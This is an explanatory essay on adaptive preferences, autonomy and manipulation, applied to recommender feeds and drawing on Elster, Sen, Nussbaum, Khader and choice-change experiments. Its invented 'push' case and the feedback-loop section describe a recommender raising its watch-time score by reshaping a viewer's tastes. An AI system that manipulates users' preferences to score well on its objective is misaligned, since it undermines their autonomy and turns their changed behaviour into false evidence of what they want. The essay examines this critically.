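# Adaptive preferences, autonomy and manipulation by recommenders and AI assistants

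## Preferences, autonomy and influence

Recommenders and AI assistants now shape much of what people read, watch and buy. A recommender is a system that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as the videos in a feed. Companies train these systems to give people what they prefer, but the systems also change what people prefer, and a system that changes a preference and then satisfies it will score well. Philosophers and economists discussed the general problem long before these systems existed, using the term adaptive preferences for preferences that have adjusted to the options a person has or believes they have. Some writers keep the term for adjustments that are bad for the person. A separate literature on autonomy and manipulation deals with how one party may influence another's choices.

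### Three senses of "preference"

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from a desire, which has a single object. A person can desire tea, but prefers tea to coffee. The word "preference" has three common senses, which require different evidence.

Economists mostly infer preferences from choices. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on preferences, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y. These "revealed" preferences can be identified without asking people what they want, but the inference can fail. In one of the entry's examples, a dinner guest named Erna declines dessert when the basket holds a single apple, because taking the last piece would be rude,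 but takes the apple when there is also an orange. She likes apples equally in both cases. Franklin and colleagues cite a more general problem, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's (2018) formal result that observation alone cannot establish both what a person prefers and how rationally they pursue it. Someone who watches videos until two in the morning may prefer videos to sleep, or may prefer sleep and fail to act on it. The choices are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a further assumption about what rational behaviour looks like.

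An alternative to inferring preferences from choices is to ask people what they prefer. Unlike choices, stated preferences can cover options a person has never been offered. However, people do not always answer honestly, and the wording of a question can sway the answer.

Preferences held on reflection are those a person would have after thinking the matter through with good information. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, calls them informed preferences. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Medicine A is the one that works, so his informed preference is for A, though his actual preference is for B. Harsanyi concedes that an informed preference is a theoretical construct that nobody can observe directly. The conditions for reflection are also disputed. Philosophers usually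 ask for calm and clear thinking, but Franklin and colleagues note that a person may feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of life. Choosing one set of conditions already relies on a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have. Franklin and colleagues also describe preference-change preferences, which concern how, and by what causes, one's preferences change. A listener might be glad to develop a taste for opera by going to performances but object to acquiring the same taste from a subliminal message.

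### Why preference satisfaction became a goal

Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons took utility to be a quantity of happiness. Their successors replaced happiness with preference. Harsanyi gives two reasons for the change: it freed economics from an outdated psychology in which people pursue only pleasure, and it replaced private feelings with observable choices. According to the philosopher Chris Heathwood's *Desire-fulfillment theory*, welfare economists first took the satisfaction of preferences as a sign of well-being and later came to treat it as well-being itself.

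Utilitarians, who judge actions by the welfare they produce, have their own argument for the same goal. Harsanyi argues that people want real success, money and love, not a convincing illusion of them. They also want things for others. Parents who make sacrifices for a child, for example, mainly want the child to be happy and are only secondarily seeking their own happiness. Satisfying a preference in this sense means bringing about what the person prefers, whether or not they then feel satisfied. The view also has anti-paternalist appeal, because it treats a person's own wants as the final standard of what is good for them.

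The preference-satisfaction theory of welfare has well-known trouble with wants that are misinformed, self-defeating or malicious. The usual remedy is to filter or refine preferences before counting them, which raises the question of who does the filtering. Amartya Sen identified a further difficulty. People choose partly out of concern for others, or from commitment to a tradition or cause, so a theory cannot tie preference tightly to both choice and welfare. Fanciullo concludes in *On Sense and Preference* that welfare economists have been using "preference" in two senses, one closely connected only to choice and the other only to welfare. If so, a log of choices may predict people's next choices very well and still be a poor guide to what is good for them.

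Engineers adopted preference satisfaction as a goal for practical reasons. By about 2010, research on recommenders had established that recorded behaviour is more plentiful than ratings and reflects what users do rather than what they say. In the best-known result, described in *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube changed its main target around 2011–2012 from click-through rate (the share of displayed items that users click) to watch time and session length. Clicks, watch time and similar behaviour are called engagement when a company uses them as a sign of preference. Engagement is a biased sign of preference. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behaviour in high-volume settings disproportionately reflects fast, emotional reactions, so a model fitted to it learns more about what people react to than about what they would choose on reflection.

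The same goal appears in proposals for AI in general. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that a machine's objective should be to "maximise the realization of human preferences". Franklin and colleagues reply that any attempt to do this is futile unless the designers acknowledge that AI can change those preferences.

### How a recommender works

A recommender works in a loop. It gathers candidate items, predicts how likely the user is to click, watch, like or block each one, ranks the items by a score based on those predictions, and records what the user does next. The predictions draw on the user's own history, the behaviour of people with similar histories (collaborative filtering) and features of the items, as Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. A current example is the social network X, which released the code of its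 "For You" feed in January 2026. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the feed ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement rather than by hand-written rules, and CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) adds that the scoring is designed to increase likes and reduce blocks. Users' responses update the model, which then selects the next feed. The recommender thus becomes a cause of the preferences it is used to predict. Users can respond only to what they are shown, and what they watch creates new preferences as well as expressing old ones. The system then uses their changed behaviour as new evidence of their tastes. The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) bears on the system's part in this loop. A temporary campaign raised engagement, and the gain outlasted the campaign, which the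 paper attributes to the recommender having updated on users' responses in the meantime.

Some economists would deny that this loop changes preferences. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing are all compatible with stable tastes, once one allows for changes in prices, income and information. On that view, users learn from a feed what is available, but their tastes stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences counters that adults lose interest in their favourite childhood activities, and that ideas such as self-restraint and the refinement of taste are hard to make sense of if tastes never change. The dispute matters less to a designer than it might seem, because even if some deeper taste stays fixed, a user's ranking of one kind of video above another can change, and the recommender estimates and acts on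 that ranking.

### Autonomy and kinds of influence

Autonomy means governing one's life by wants and judgements that are in some sense one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that philosophers usually set two kinds of conditions for it. Competency conditions require that the person can reason, exercise self-control and avoid systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the wants belong to the person, which many philosophers take to mean that the person could reflect on them and endorse them. Autonomy differs from freedom, which concerns whether people can act on their wants. Locking a library makes a reader less free to read, but the wish to read is still the reader's own. A person can also lack autonomy in only one area of life, as some addicted smokers do.

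People can be autonomous even though others influence their tastes, as happens to everyone. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that a recommendation can lead users to something they would never have thought of and leave them just as autonomous. They also distinguish autonomy as a condition that people meet or fail to meet from autonomy as a right to be treated as someone who makes their own decisions. An attempt at influence can therefore be wrong even when it fails. For example, a misleading advertising campaign violates the right even if experienced users see through it and remain autonomous in the first sense.

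Three kinds of influence recur in the literature. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can weigh and reject. Coercion uses force, or threats that leave no acceptable alternative. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the robber's "Your money or your life" as the standard case. Recommenders seldom coerce in this sense. Bonicalzi and colleagues call it mild coercion when a site makes users watch an advertisement before a video, but a user who refuses loses only the video.

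Manipulation is harder to define. It is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and that is flawed in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with Irving, who fails to persuade Tonya by argument and so exaggerates the benefits of what he wants her to do, makes her feel guilty, nags her, or leads her to doubt her own judgement. Most people would call these tactics manipulative. But dressing well for an interview and printing graphic warnings about smoking are also neither argument nor threat, and they seem innocent. If everything between argument and threat counted as manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, then rational persuasion would be the only legitimate influence, which few accept. A definition therefore has to separate the objectionable kinds of influence from the rest. The leading definitions differ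 on whether those are the kinds that bypass reason, trick people, or apply pressure.

### Two separate questions

Anyone who assesses a changed preference must decide whether it deserves satisfaction and whether the influence that produced it was acceptable. These questions need separate answers because all four combinations occur.

A preference and the influence that produced it can both be good, as when a doctor shows a patient sound evidence that walking will ease his back pain, and he comes to prefer walking to work over driving. A good preference can also come from a trick. Suppose a teacher falsely tells a student that all her friends have signed up for a course. She enrols and comes to love the subject, and the course sharpens her judgement and opens careers to her. A bad preference can come from honest information, as when a man reads an accurate report of how his business partner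 cheated him and ends up wanting the partner's children to suffer for it. Both the preference and the influence are bad when a lender hides the true cost of a loan and shames a customer about her old car until she prefers a new one that she cannot pay for.

The practical responses differ accordingly. The teacher should stop lying, but nobody should take the student out of the course. The cheated man's newspaper did nothing wrong, but no one has a reason to help him get revenge. A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation shows that how someone is influenced matters even when the result is good. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner, and when she is tempted to go back, Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may well have done the right thing on balance, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. That judgement doesn't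 depend on any doubt about her decision.

The questions are separate but related. Some accounts judge a preference partly by how it was formed, so on those accounts a finding about the influence is evidence about the preference. Other facts can outweigh that evidence, as the student's case suggests.

### An invented example: the viewer

In a hypothetical case, a viewer uses a video feed every evening. In the first week, 40% of the videos the viewer chooses are short clips and 60% are documentaries. Twelve weeks later, 85% are clips. When the company surveys the viewer, the viewer reports being satisfied.

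The viewer's choices suggest that they now prefer clips. The survey adds less than it appears to, because a person can be satisfied with a feed without having said that clips are better than documentaries, and nobody has asked what the viewer would want on reflection. Satisfaction also depends on when it is measured. Harsanyi defines a person's level of satisfaction by their present preferences and counts this as an advantage, because it avoids the difficulties that changing desires create for theories of utility. But in the viewer's case, this definition hides the change in preferences that is at issue. The feed is excellent by the viewer's tastes in week twelve but poor by their tastes in week one.

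At least three histories fit the figures:

- **Discovery.** The feed went on offering documentaries as often as before. The viewer came across clips by instrument makers and street cooks, enjoyed them, and went looking for more.
- **Disappearance.** The company let its licences for documentaries lapse, and the feed almost stopped offering them. The viewer chose from what was left.
- **Push.** The system's objective, the quantity its developers train it to increase, was watch time. Evenings that began with clips ran longer, so the system moved clips up the feed week after week, and the viewer's taste followed.

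Discovery looks like an acceptable influence, though the preference may still be a bad one if watching the clips is making the viewer lose sleep. After the disappearance, the viewer may have no new preference, and would perhaps return to documentaries if they were available tomorrow. Or the viewer may have stopped wanting them without noticing, which the philosopher Jon Elster calls sour grapes. The push raises the most serious doubt about influence, because the system scored better by changing the viewer (an influence incentive), yet the resulting taste could be as worthwhile as the student's love of her subject.

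A record of what the feed displayed would narrow down the explanations for the shift towards clips. The recommender experiment described above splits a change in consumption into what the system serves and how users respond to it, and the same split works here. Suppose that in week one the feed offered 40% clips and the viewer was equally likely to open an offered clip or an offered documentary. If the feed offers 85% clips in week twelve, clips will make up 85% of choices even if the viewer has not changed. If the feed still offers 40% clips, the viewer must now be 8.5 times as likely to open an offered clip as an offered documentary. If it offers 70% clips, that ratio is about 2.4, and both effects contribute to the shift.

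Even the full record would not show why the viewer became more willing to open clips. Explaining the change requires comparing the viewer's preferences with how they would have developed under a stated alternative, such as a chronological feed or no feed at all.

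## Judging a preference by how it was formed

One way to judge a changed preference is by its history. Two viewers may both prefer clips to documentaries, but on this approach one preference can deserve less weight because of how it arose. The best-known account of this kind is Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983).

### The fox and the grapes

A hungry fox wants ripe grapes that hang too high for him to reach, and this makes him uncomfortable. Without noticing the change, he comes to think the grapes are sour and stops wanting them, and the discomfort goes away. His preference changed because the grapes were out of reach, not because of how they taste. Elster calls a preference formed in this way adaptive.

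Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book that the fable doesn't quite fit the idea. The fox ends up with a false belief about the grapes, but he could have stopped wanting them without misjudging their taste. That second kind of change is probably more common with recommenders. A viewer can lose interest in documentaries without believing anything false about them.

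Elster's title chapter, *Sour grapes*, criticizes utilitarianism, or any theory that ranks outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Under such a theory, keeping the fox from the grapes is no loss, because he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he was convinced that he would never get them. It is hard to justify excluding him by citing a preference that his exclusion produced.

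Holton separates two problems. First, if people's wants adapted to anything, every policy would satisfy everyone and the theory would give no guidance. A video company would have this problem if it surveyed the users of two catalogues, since fully adapted users would report being satisfied with either. Second, satisfying an adapted want doesn't seem good enough, since the fox copes well without the grapes but would have been better off with them.

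### What Elster does not object to

Elster objects to only some preferences that adapt to circumstances. In character planning, a person knowingly adjusts their wants to what is possible. A runner with a ruined knee, for example, might take up swimming and work at enjoying it. Stoics and Buddhists recommend something similar as a general policy. Elster notes that sour grapes usually makes people think less of what they can't have, and tends to do so more than the situation requires. Character planning can stop at the right point, and it usually works by making people think more of what they can have. Elster also came to doubt how far it can go, because trying to reach some states, such as spontaneity, prevents a person from reaching them.

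Unlike character planning, precommitment changes a person's options and leaves their wants alone. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens, and a viewer does the same by installing a blocker that hides clips after ten o'clock. One choice can involve both. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, discusses a soldier who asks for a posting to the front. The soldier gives up the option of safety, and may also hope that combat will make him braver, which would be character planning.

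Manipulation by others differs from sour grapes because someone else sets out to change the person's wants. In the fable, the fox's own mind changes what it wants, and nobody needs to intend the result. Others may still benefit, as when a company drops its documentaries to save money and viewers stop missing them, whether or not anyone planned it.

Learning is the hardest case to separate from sour grapes. Someone who has tried both city and country life may come to prefer the country on good evidence. Elster's distinction between reversible and irreversible changes suggests a test. If a want faded only because the option was unavailable, it should return once the option is available again. Restoring the option should make little difference if the person learned something about it, because what they learned is still true.

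Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) offers a psychological reason to expect the original preference to return quickly. On his reading of Elster's examples, people habitually dwell on the faults of what they can't have, which hides a desire that never went away. When a lover or a promotion becomes available, they readily admit that they wanted it all along.

Mongin's summary of Elster shows that the test can't distinguish learning from habit, since both are hard to reverse and look the same from the outside. Mongin's example is a farmer who once worked in the city and has gone back to the land. He may know from experience that farming suits him better, or he may be addicted to it.

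Another difficulty Mongin raises is that Elster's approach needs more information than a comparison of satisfied preferences before and after a change. The comparison needs only people's views of situations they have lived in, while Elster's approach also needs their views of options they can't have, and sometimes of options that have never existed. A viewer who used to watch documentaries can say how much they would like to have them back, but their answer about a kind of programme that no feed has ever offered would be closer to a guess.

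### Colburn's repair

Elster argues that sour grapes preferences are flawed because they are not autonomous. He defines autonomy only negatively, as whatever remains once the desires shaped by faulty processes are removed. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say which processes are faulty.

Colburn also argues that Elster distinguishes sour grapes from character planning in three different ways, none of which works. Elster sometimes calls sour grapes a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. He sometimes stresses that sour grapes is unconscious, but the onset of hunger is also unconscious and doesn't threaten anyone's autonomy. And he sometimes says that blind drives shape preferences in sour grapes, whereas meta-preferences shape them in character planning. Colburn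 replies that a meta-preference can itself be an adaptation. A wife in a sexist society may want to have only obedient desires because she has never had room for any others.

Colburn's own proposal starts by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. On his account, covert influence undermines autonomy. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only while it stays hidden from them. In an example he borrows, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and at the interval the audience wants ice cream, believing they want it for its taste. If someone tells them about the advertisements, they will either find their own reasons for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the advertisements no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold.

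The fox is in the same position. He can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that his only reason for believing it is the height of the vine. The runner who took up swimming, by contrast, knows why she did it. So sour grapes is always covert, while the decision to undertake character planning never is, although the planner might still hire a hypnotist to carry it out. Colburn admits that the repair will not persuade anyone who understands autonomy differently.

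The useful distinction for designers is between what a user happens not to know and what has to stay hidden for the influence to work. Few viewers know how their feed ranks videos, but this ignorance alone doesn't make the influence covert. The more important question is whether the preference would survive an honest explanation. A company could tell the viewer, "You mostly watch clips now because we stopped renewing our documentaries," and see whether the viewer still prefers clips. A preference that persists is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already do.

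### Two objections

Breakey's main objection is that adapting to circumstances is often sensible. A want that has almost no chance of being fulfilled brings disappointment and anxiety, and it takes effort away from wants that could be fulfilled. The Stoics and Epicureans therefore advised people to let such wants go, which Breakey calls Hellenistic adaptation. He contrasts this with the reasoning of the fox, who concludes that something is not worth wanting because he can't have it. That conclusion doesn't follow, even though the fox may well be happier if he stops wanting it.

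Elster could accept the deliberate cases as character planning. The dispute is about less deliberate cases, such as that of a man who burns his old photographs and tells himself to get over a former lover. Breakey counts even largely unconscious adjustments as reasonable if they respond to real frustration. Colburn's criterion can accommodate many of these. The man could learn that he stopped loving her because it was hopeless, and be glad of it, so the explanation did not have to stay hidden from him.

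Breakey argues that an adapted preference can give a person good reason to accept or refuse something for themselves, but not to shape other people's opportunities, because those people may be in different circumstances. Recommenders that use collaborative filtering routinely let some users' adapted preferences shape what others are offered. Suppose that early users of a feed with few documentaries sensibly settle for clips. The system then treats their choices as evidence about newcomers with similar histories, and shows the newcomers clips as well. But those choices are poor evidence of what the newcomers would want from a fuller catalogue.

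The other objection is that a bad origin doesn't make a preference bad, as with the student whose teacher lied to get her onto a course she came to love. Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune and forced her to practise tennis as a child. As an adult, she loves the game. Breakey draws here on the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who asks whether a person would endorse a preference on reflection, however they acquired it.

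The objection succeeds against anyone who would ignore Amy's love of tennis because of where it came from. It is weaker against Elster's original argument, which was about using a preference to justify the treatment that produced it. A viewer's new taste for clips is a reason to keep offering clips, but it does not show that removing the documentaries was harmless.

### Experiments on choice and liking

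Elster's account includes the psychological claim that people can come to think less of something without learning anything new about it. The closest large body of experiments began with the psychologist Jack Brehm in 1956. In Brehm's "free-choice" design, participants rate or rank a set of objects, choose between two they valued about equally, and then rate or rank the set again. Typically the chosen object goes up and the rejected one goes down, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. *Neuromodulation of choice-induced preference changes* (2023) sets out the standard explanation, cognitive dissonance, in which giving up something attractive causes discomfort that people relieve by devaluing what they rejected or thinking more highly of what they chose.

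Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that the usual design would produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences changed. Their simplest illustration, which concerns an experiment with children and monkeys, assumes that a child has a fixed ranking of apple, banana and cherry, and that all six possible rankings are equally likely. If the child picks apple over banana, three rankings remain: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana. Cherry ranks above banana in two of them, so a child who is then offered banana or cherry has a two-in-three chance of picking cherry. An experimenter who expected an even split would wrongly conclude that rejecting the banana had made the child like it less.

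Rankings by adults raise the same problem because they are noisy. If a person ranks one print seventh and another ninth, but then chooses the ninth, they probably liked that print more than their first ranking suggested. Their second ranking will tend to correct the error, and the correction will look like a change of preference.

To test this, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half the students made the choice after the first ranking, and the other half after the second. In the first group, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. In the second group they moved apart by an average of 1.75 places, although the students had not yet made the choice that supposedly caused the movement. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but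 the study was small. Its reported standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.9 to 1.8 places, so choosing could still have had a real effect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi later found, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), that the theorem in Chen and Risen's paper was incorrect as stated, though it holds in a particular case. The result with the art prints does not depend on the theorem.

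Other researchers removed the problem by using choices that carried no information about what participants already liked. Sharot (2010) led people to believe that they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to see, when a computer was picking at random. Johansson (2013) used a "choice blindness" design, in which the experimenter misleads participants about which option they chose. In both studies, people's later preferences moved towards what they believed they had chosen. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reviewed the corrected designs and reported an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26). *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), a later meta-analysis, also concluded that the effect is real.

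Some careful tests have found no effect of choice on preference. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports none in an experiment that asked participants to compare the items directly. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a larger preregistered experiment with real money. They first offered each participant a target lottery alongside another, randomly selected to be plainly better or plainly worse, so that chance determined whether the participant rejected or took the target. Participants then chose between the target and a third lottery, and repeated this for eight targets. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had taken the targets earlier chose them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. This is good evidence that merely picking something does not make people like it more, at least with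 gambles. It is weaker evidence about dissonance, because participants gave up nothing attractive when they turned down a plainly worse lottery.

The evidence on how long the change lasts is mixed. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one early experiment in which the effect held steady for half an hour and another in which it had disappeared after ninety minutes. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports a study in which people still rated the holiday destinations they had chosen more highly three years later. The change appeared only when they had made the choice themselves, not when a computer had told them what to choose.

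That last result is a problem for anyone who cites these experiments in support of Elster, because the fox never had the chance to take the grapes and so did not turn them down. The experiments make it plausible that people slightly devalue options they have rejected, even without new information, but they don't establish that people devalue options that someone else has taken away. They may fit the feed that pushes clips better than the feed that loses its documentaries, because viewers of the first feed keep choosing clips while documentaries are still on offer.

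### Bringing back the documentaries

A feed controls which options a person sees, so its designer can restore earlier options, which Elster could only imagine doing. Suppose the company renews its licences and, for six weeks, shows the viewer the week-one mix of 40% clips and 60% documentaries, in equally prominent positions. Prominence matters because someone who has stopped looking for documentaries won't find them at the bottom of the feed.

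If clips fall from 85% of the viewer's choices back to about 40% when documentaries return, the shortage of documentaries was keeping the share of clips high. The viewer's earlier choices could still reflect either sour grapes or a lack of options for someone who wanted documentaries all along. To tell which, the company can ask the viewer, before restoring documentaries, how much they would like to see them again. A viewer who says they miss documentaries and then returns to them never had an adaptive preference. Elster's description fits much better if the viewer says they have lost interest but goes back within days of seeing documentaries again.

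The old taste may also return only partly. If clips settle at 60% of choices, the viewer is still 2.25 times as likely to open an offered clip as an offered documentary, so part of the new taste has outlasted the shortage.

The timing of a viewer's return to documentaries affects how to interpret it. A burst of interest in the first week may reflect novelty, or the opposite of sour grapes, in which people want something more because they can't have it. A slow return is also ambiguous, since six weeks of prominent documentaries could create a taste for them or revive an old one. A quick return that lasts best supports sour grapes, but it shows only that the preference for clips depended on the shortage. It doesn't show whether documentaries are better for the viewer, which is the kind of question Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raise about adapted preferences.

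The company would also need to study more than one viewer, and Chen and Risen's criticism applies to how it compares them. Suppose an analyst takes viewers who rated clips and documentaries similarly, groups them by which they later chose, and finds after a month that the groups' ratings have diverged. Some of that difference would appear even if nobody's tastes had changed. The company should instead decide at random which viewers get the documentaries back, as researchers do in field experiments with feeds.

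If the viewer keeps choosing clips after the documentaries return, the result is harder to interpret. The viewer may have learned that clips by instrument makers are more rewarding than they expected. Or, after twelve weeks of clips, they may be in the habit of opening whatever is short and out of practice at following an hour-long film. Waiting longer may not show which explanation is right. *Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were trained to respond to certain items on a cue, without any external reward. In one of the two groups, the odds of choosing those items were still raised three months later (an odds ratio of 1.26, where 1 means no effect), although the training had given people no information about how good the items were. In the other group, which trained with a different kind of cue, the effect was gone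 within a month.

Elster separates habit from learning by looking for a divided self, a person who keeps doing something that another part of them resists. Mongin finds the idea relevant but sketchy. Still, it suggests that a viewer who sets a limit on clips and keeps overriding it, or who deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Monday, is probably not acting on something they learned. But many people are content with their habits, and for them neither the viewing record nor the restored documentaries will distinguish habit from learning.

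## Judging a preference by what it does for the person

To decide whether a preference is bad for the person who has it, a designer needs some view of what is good for people, because the preference's history doesn't settle the question. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader have done most to supply such a view, though they wrote about poverty and the position of women rather than media.

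### Satisfaction and deprivation

Sen argued that people adjust their desires to what seems feasible. He wrote in 1985 that practical possibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Ingrid Robeyns quotes the line in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* to explain why Sen rejects happiness and satisfied desire as measures of well-being. Someone who has gone hungry for years may learn to want little and to enjoy small comforts. If an interviewer asks how her life is going, she sincerely rates it well. Her rating understates her deprivation, and a government that relied on such ratings would send help to less deprived people who rated their lives lower.

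Sen's evidence includes a health survey in India in 1944, just after the Great Bengal Famine. According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), 48.5% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of widows did, although the widows had higher rates of malnutrition and related illness. They were used to going without, often so that their families could eat.

This argument doesn't depend on Elster's account of sour grapes. Whether the widows lowered their expectations without noticing or never had higher ones, their answers are a poor guide to their health.

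Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, what a person is really able to do and be. A person who fasts and a person who is starving eat equally little, but only the first has the capability to be well fed. Owning a bicycle gives someone the capability to get around only if she can ride it, the roads are passable and custom allows women to cycle.

### Nussbaum's list

People can do countless things, most of them trivial, so anyone who uses this approach has to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum lists ten that she considers central: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each.

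Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concedes that the list conflicts with what many people want, including what many women want for their own lives. She discusses Jayamma, who hauled bricks at a kiln in India. The kiln gave women heavier work than men, paid them less and denied them promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, and Nussbaum thought Jayamma seemed to have no sense of having been wronged. If justice meant satisfying people's existing wants, her acceptance would count in favour of the kiln's wages.

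Nussbaum uses the list to prevent that. On her view, a society working out what it owes people should count a habitual preference for having a central capability, but not a habitual preference for going without one. She puts no weight on how the preference arose. Most people who dream as children of being the world's best opera singer give up the dream, perhaps without noticing, and nobody distrusts what they want instead.

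Nussbaum also does not think that information alone makes a preference trustworthy. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* describes her example of educational videos from SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, which made women more aware of their options. If the videos had persuaded the women to hide indoors all day, Nussbaum says, nobody would call the change progress. People approve of the videos because they already think that self-respect and earning a living are good.

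### Khader's definition

Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) also relies on a standard of flourishing, but a deliberately vague and minimal one. Her definition of what she calls an inappropriately adaptive preference, quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, has three conditions.

For Khader, an adaptive preference must be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing. A preference for eating so little that one falls ill meets this condition, but a taste for plain food does not. Khader considers only basic flourishing because people from different cultures agree more about the basics than about the good life as a whole.

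The person must also have formed the preference under conditions bad for basic flourishing. Khader avoids saying the conditions caused the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

Finally, there must be reason to believe that the person might change the preference after examining it and living in better conditions. Elsewhere in the book, as LibreTexts quotes it, Khader instead says that the person would not have formed the preference under better conditions. A preference can meet one version and not the other. A man who began smoking at fourteen might never have started in another neighbourhood, but nothing would persuade him to stop now. Someone can test the first version by improving the conditions and talking to him, but the second depends on what he would have preferred if his conditions had been better all along, which nobody can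 observe.

Khader calls her method deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it treats some ways of living as better than others regardless of what people want, and deliberative because the people concerned help to work out what flourishing means for them. An aid worker who suspects that people have an adaptive preference first talks with them to find out how it affects their basic flourishing. If the conversation supports the suspicion, they look together for something to change.

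Much of Khader's advice is about how outsiders misdiagnose adaptive preferences. They may think someone prefers a bad situation when she is only making the best of it, or mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. They also overlook trade-offs. In one of Khader's examples, a woman risks exposure to HIV rather than anger her husband because she is protecting her income and physical safety, not because she prefers unprotected sex.

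None of the three conditions requires that the person lack autonomy, and Khader argues against adding that requirement because it would locate the problem in people's attitudes instead of in their deprivation. It would also suggest that they need to get better at choosing when they may already be choosing sensibly. She also observes that people with adaptive preferences fail to want what is good for them in some areas of life but not in others. A woman who eats last may still fight for her daughter's schooling, and an aid worker can build on that.

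The reviewer objects that these reasons are moral and practical, and can't show whether the preferences are autonomous. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the definition, because an aid worker can apply the definition without settling that question. *Political efficacy, respect for agency, and adaptive preferences* recommends considering a mixed account that keeps a condition about basic flourishing and adds one about autonomy, on the ground that respect for people's agency requires it.

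### Whether the preferences adapted, and whether it matters

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) argues that most of the women in these stories have no adapted preferences. In her account, preferring one thing to another means being disposed to choose it, given the relevant information. Jayamma would take a better job if anyone offered one. Since nobody will, she can only do the bad job with constant anger or without it, and she sensibly picks the second.

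Vasanti, another woman Nussbaum writes about, stayed for years with a violent husband because she believed she would otherwise be destitute. She ranked a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second and the street last. When her own family unexpectedly took her in, she left him. Baber contrasts her with the hostages in the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, whose preferences really had changed. They turned down help from officials and defended their captors even after being freed.

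Khader's warning about trade-offs already covers some of this. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* rejects Khader's classification and agrees with Baber that forced trade-offs are not adaptive preferences. Its example is a mother who marries a financially stable man because she can't otherwise feed her daughter.

Baber is convincing about Vasanti, whose choice changed as soon as her options did. It is harder to say whether anything had changed in Jayamma's mind. Elster's fox also jumps for the grapes once he can reach them. From this kind of behaviour, Elster infers that the desire had gone and came back, while Baber infers that the preference was there all along. Restoring the viewer's documentaries could not show which account is right, because both fit the same behaviour, but either would give the company a reason to restore them.

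Survey evidence can also be read in more than one way. Baber cites World Bank figures from Nigeria, where the share of women who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. She suggests that many women in such surveys were reporting the local rules rather than their own views, and that education taught them to distinguish the two. But the share would also have fallen if the women's own views had changed.

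LibreTexts reports that Tania Burchardt used a long-running study of people born in Britain in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds stayed in education when they had the option. This could reflect adaptation, but poorer teenagers may also have reasonably guessed that staying on would not benefit them. In development studies, David Clark judged that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support.

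The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that adaptation is a red herring. In his view, the bad outcome explains what is wrong in the familiar examples, and saying that the preference adapted adds nothing. Suppose two viewers each sleep five hours a night. One drifted into the habit while using a feed tuned for watch time, and the other has kept late hours since university. If sleeping five hours is bad for them, it is bad for both, however the habit began.

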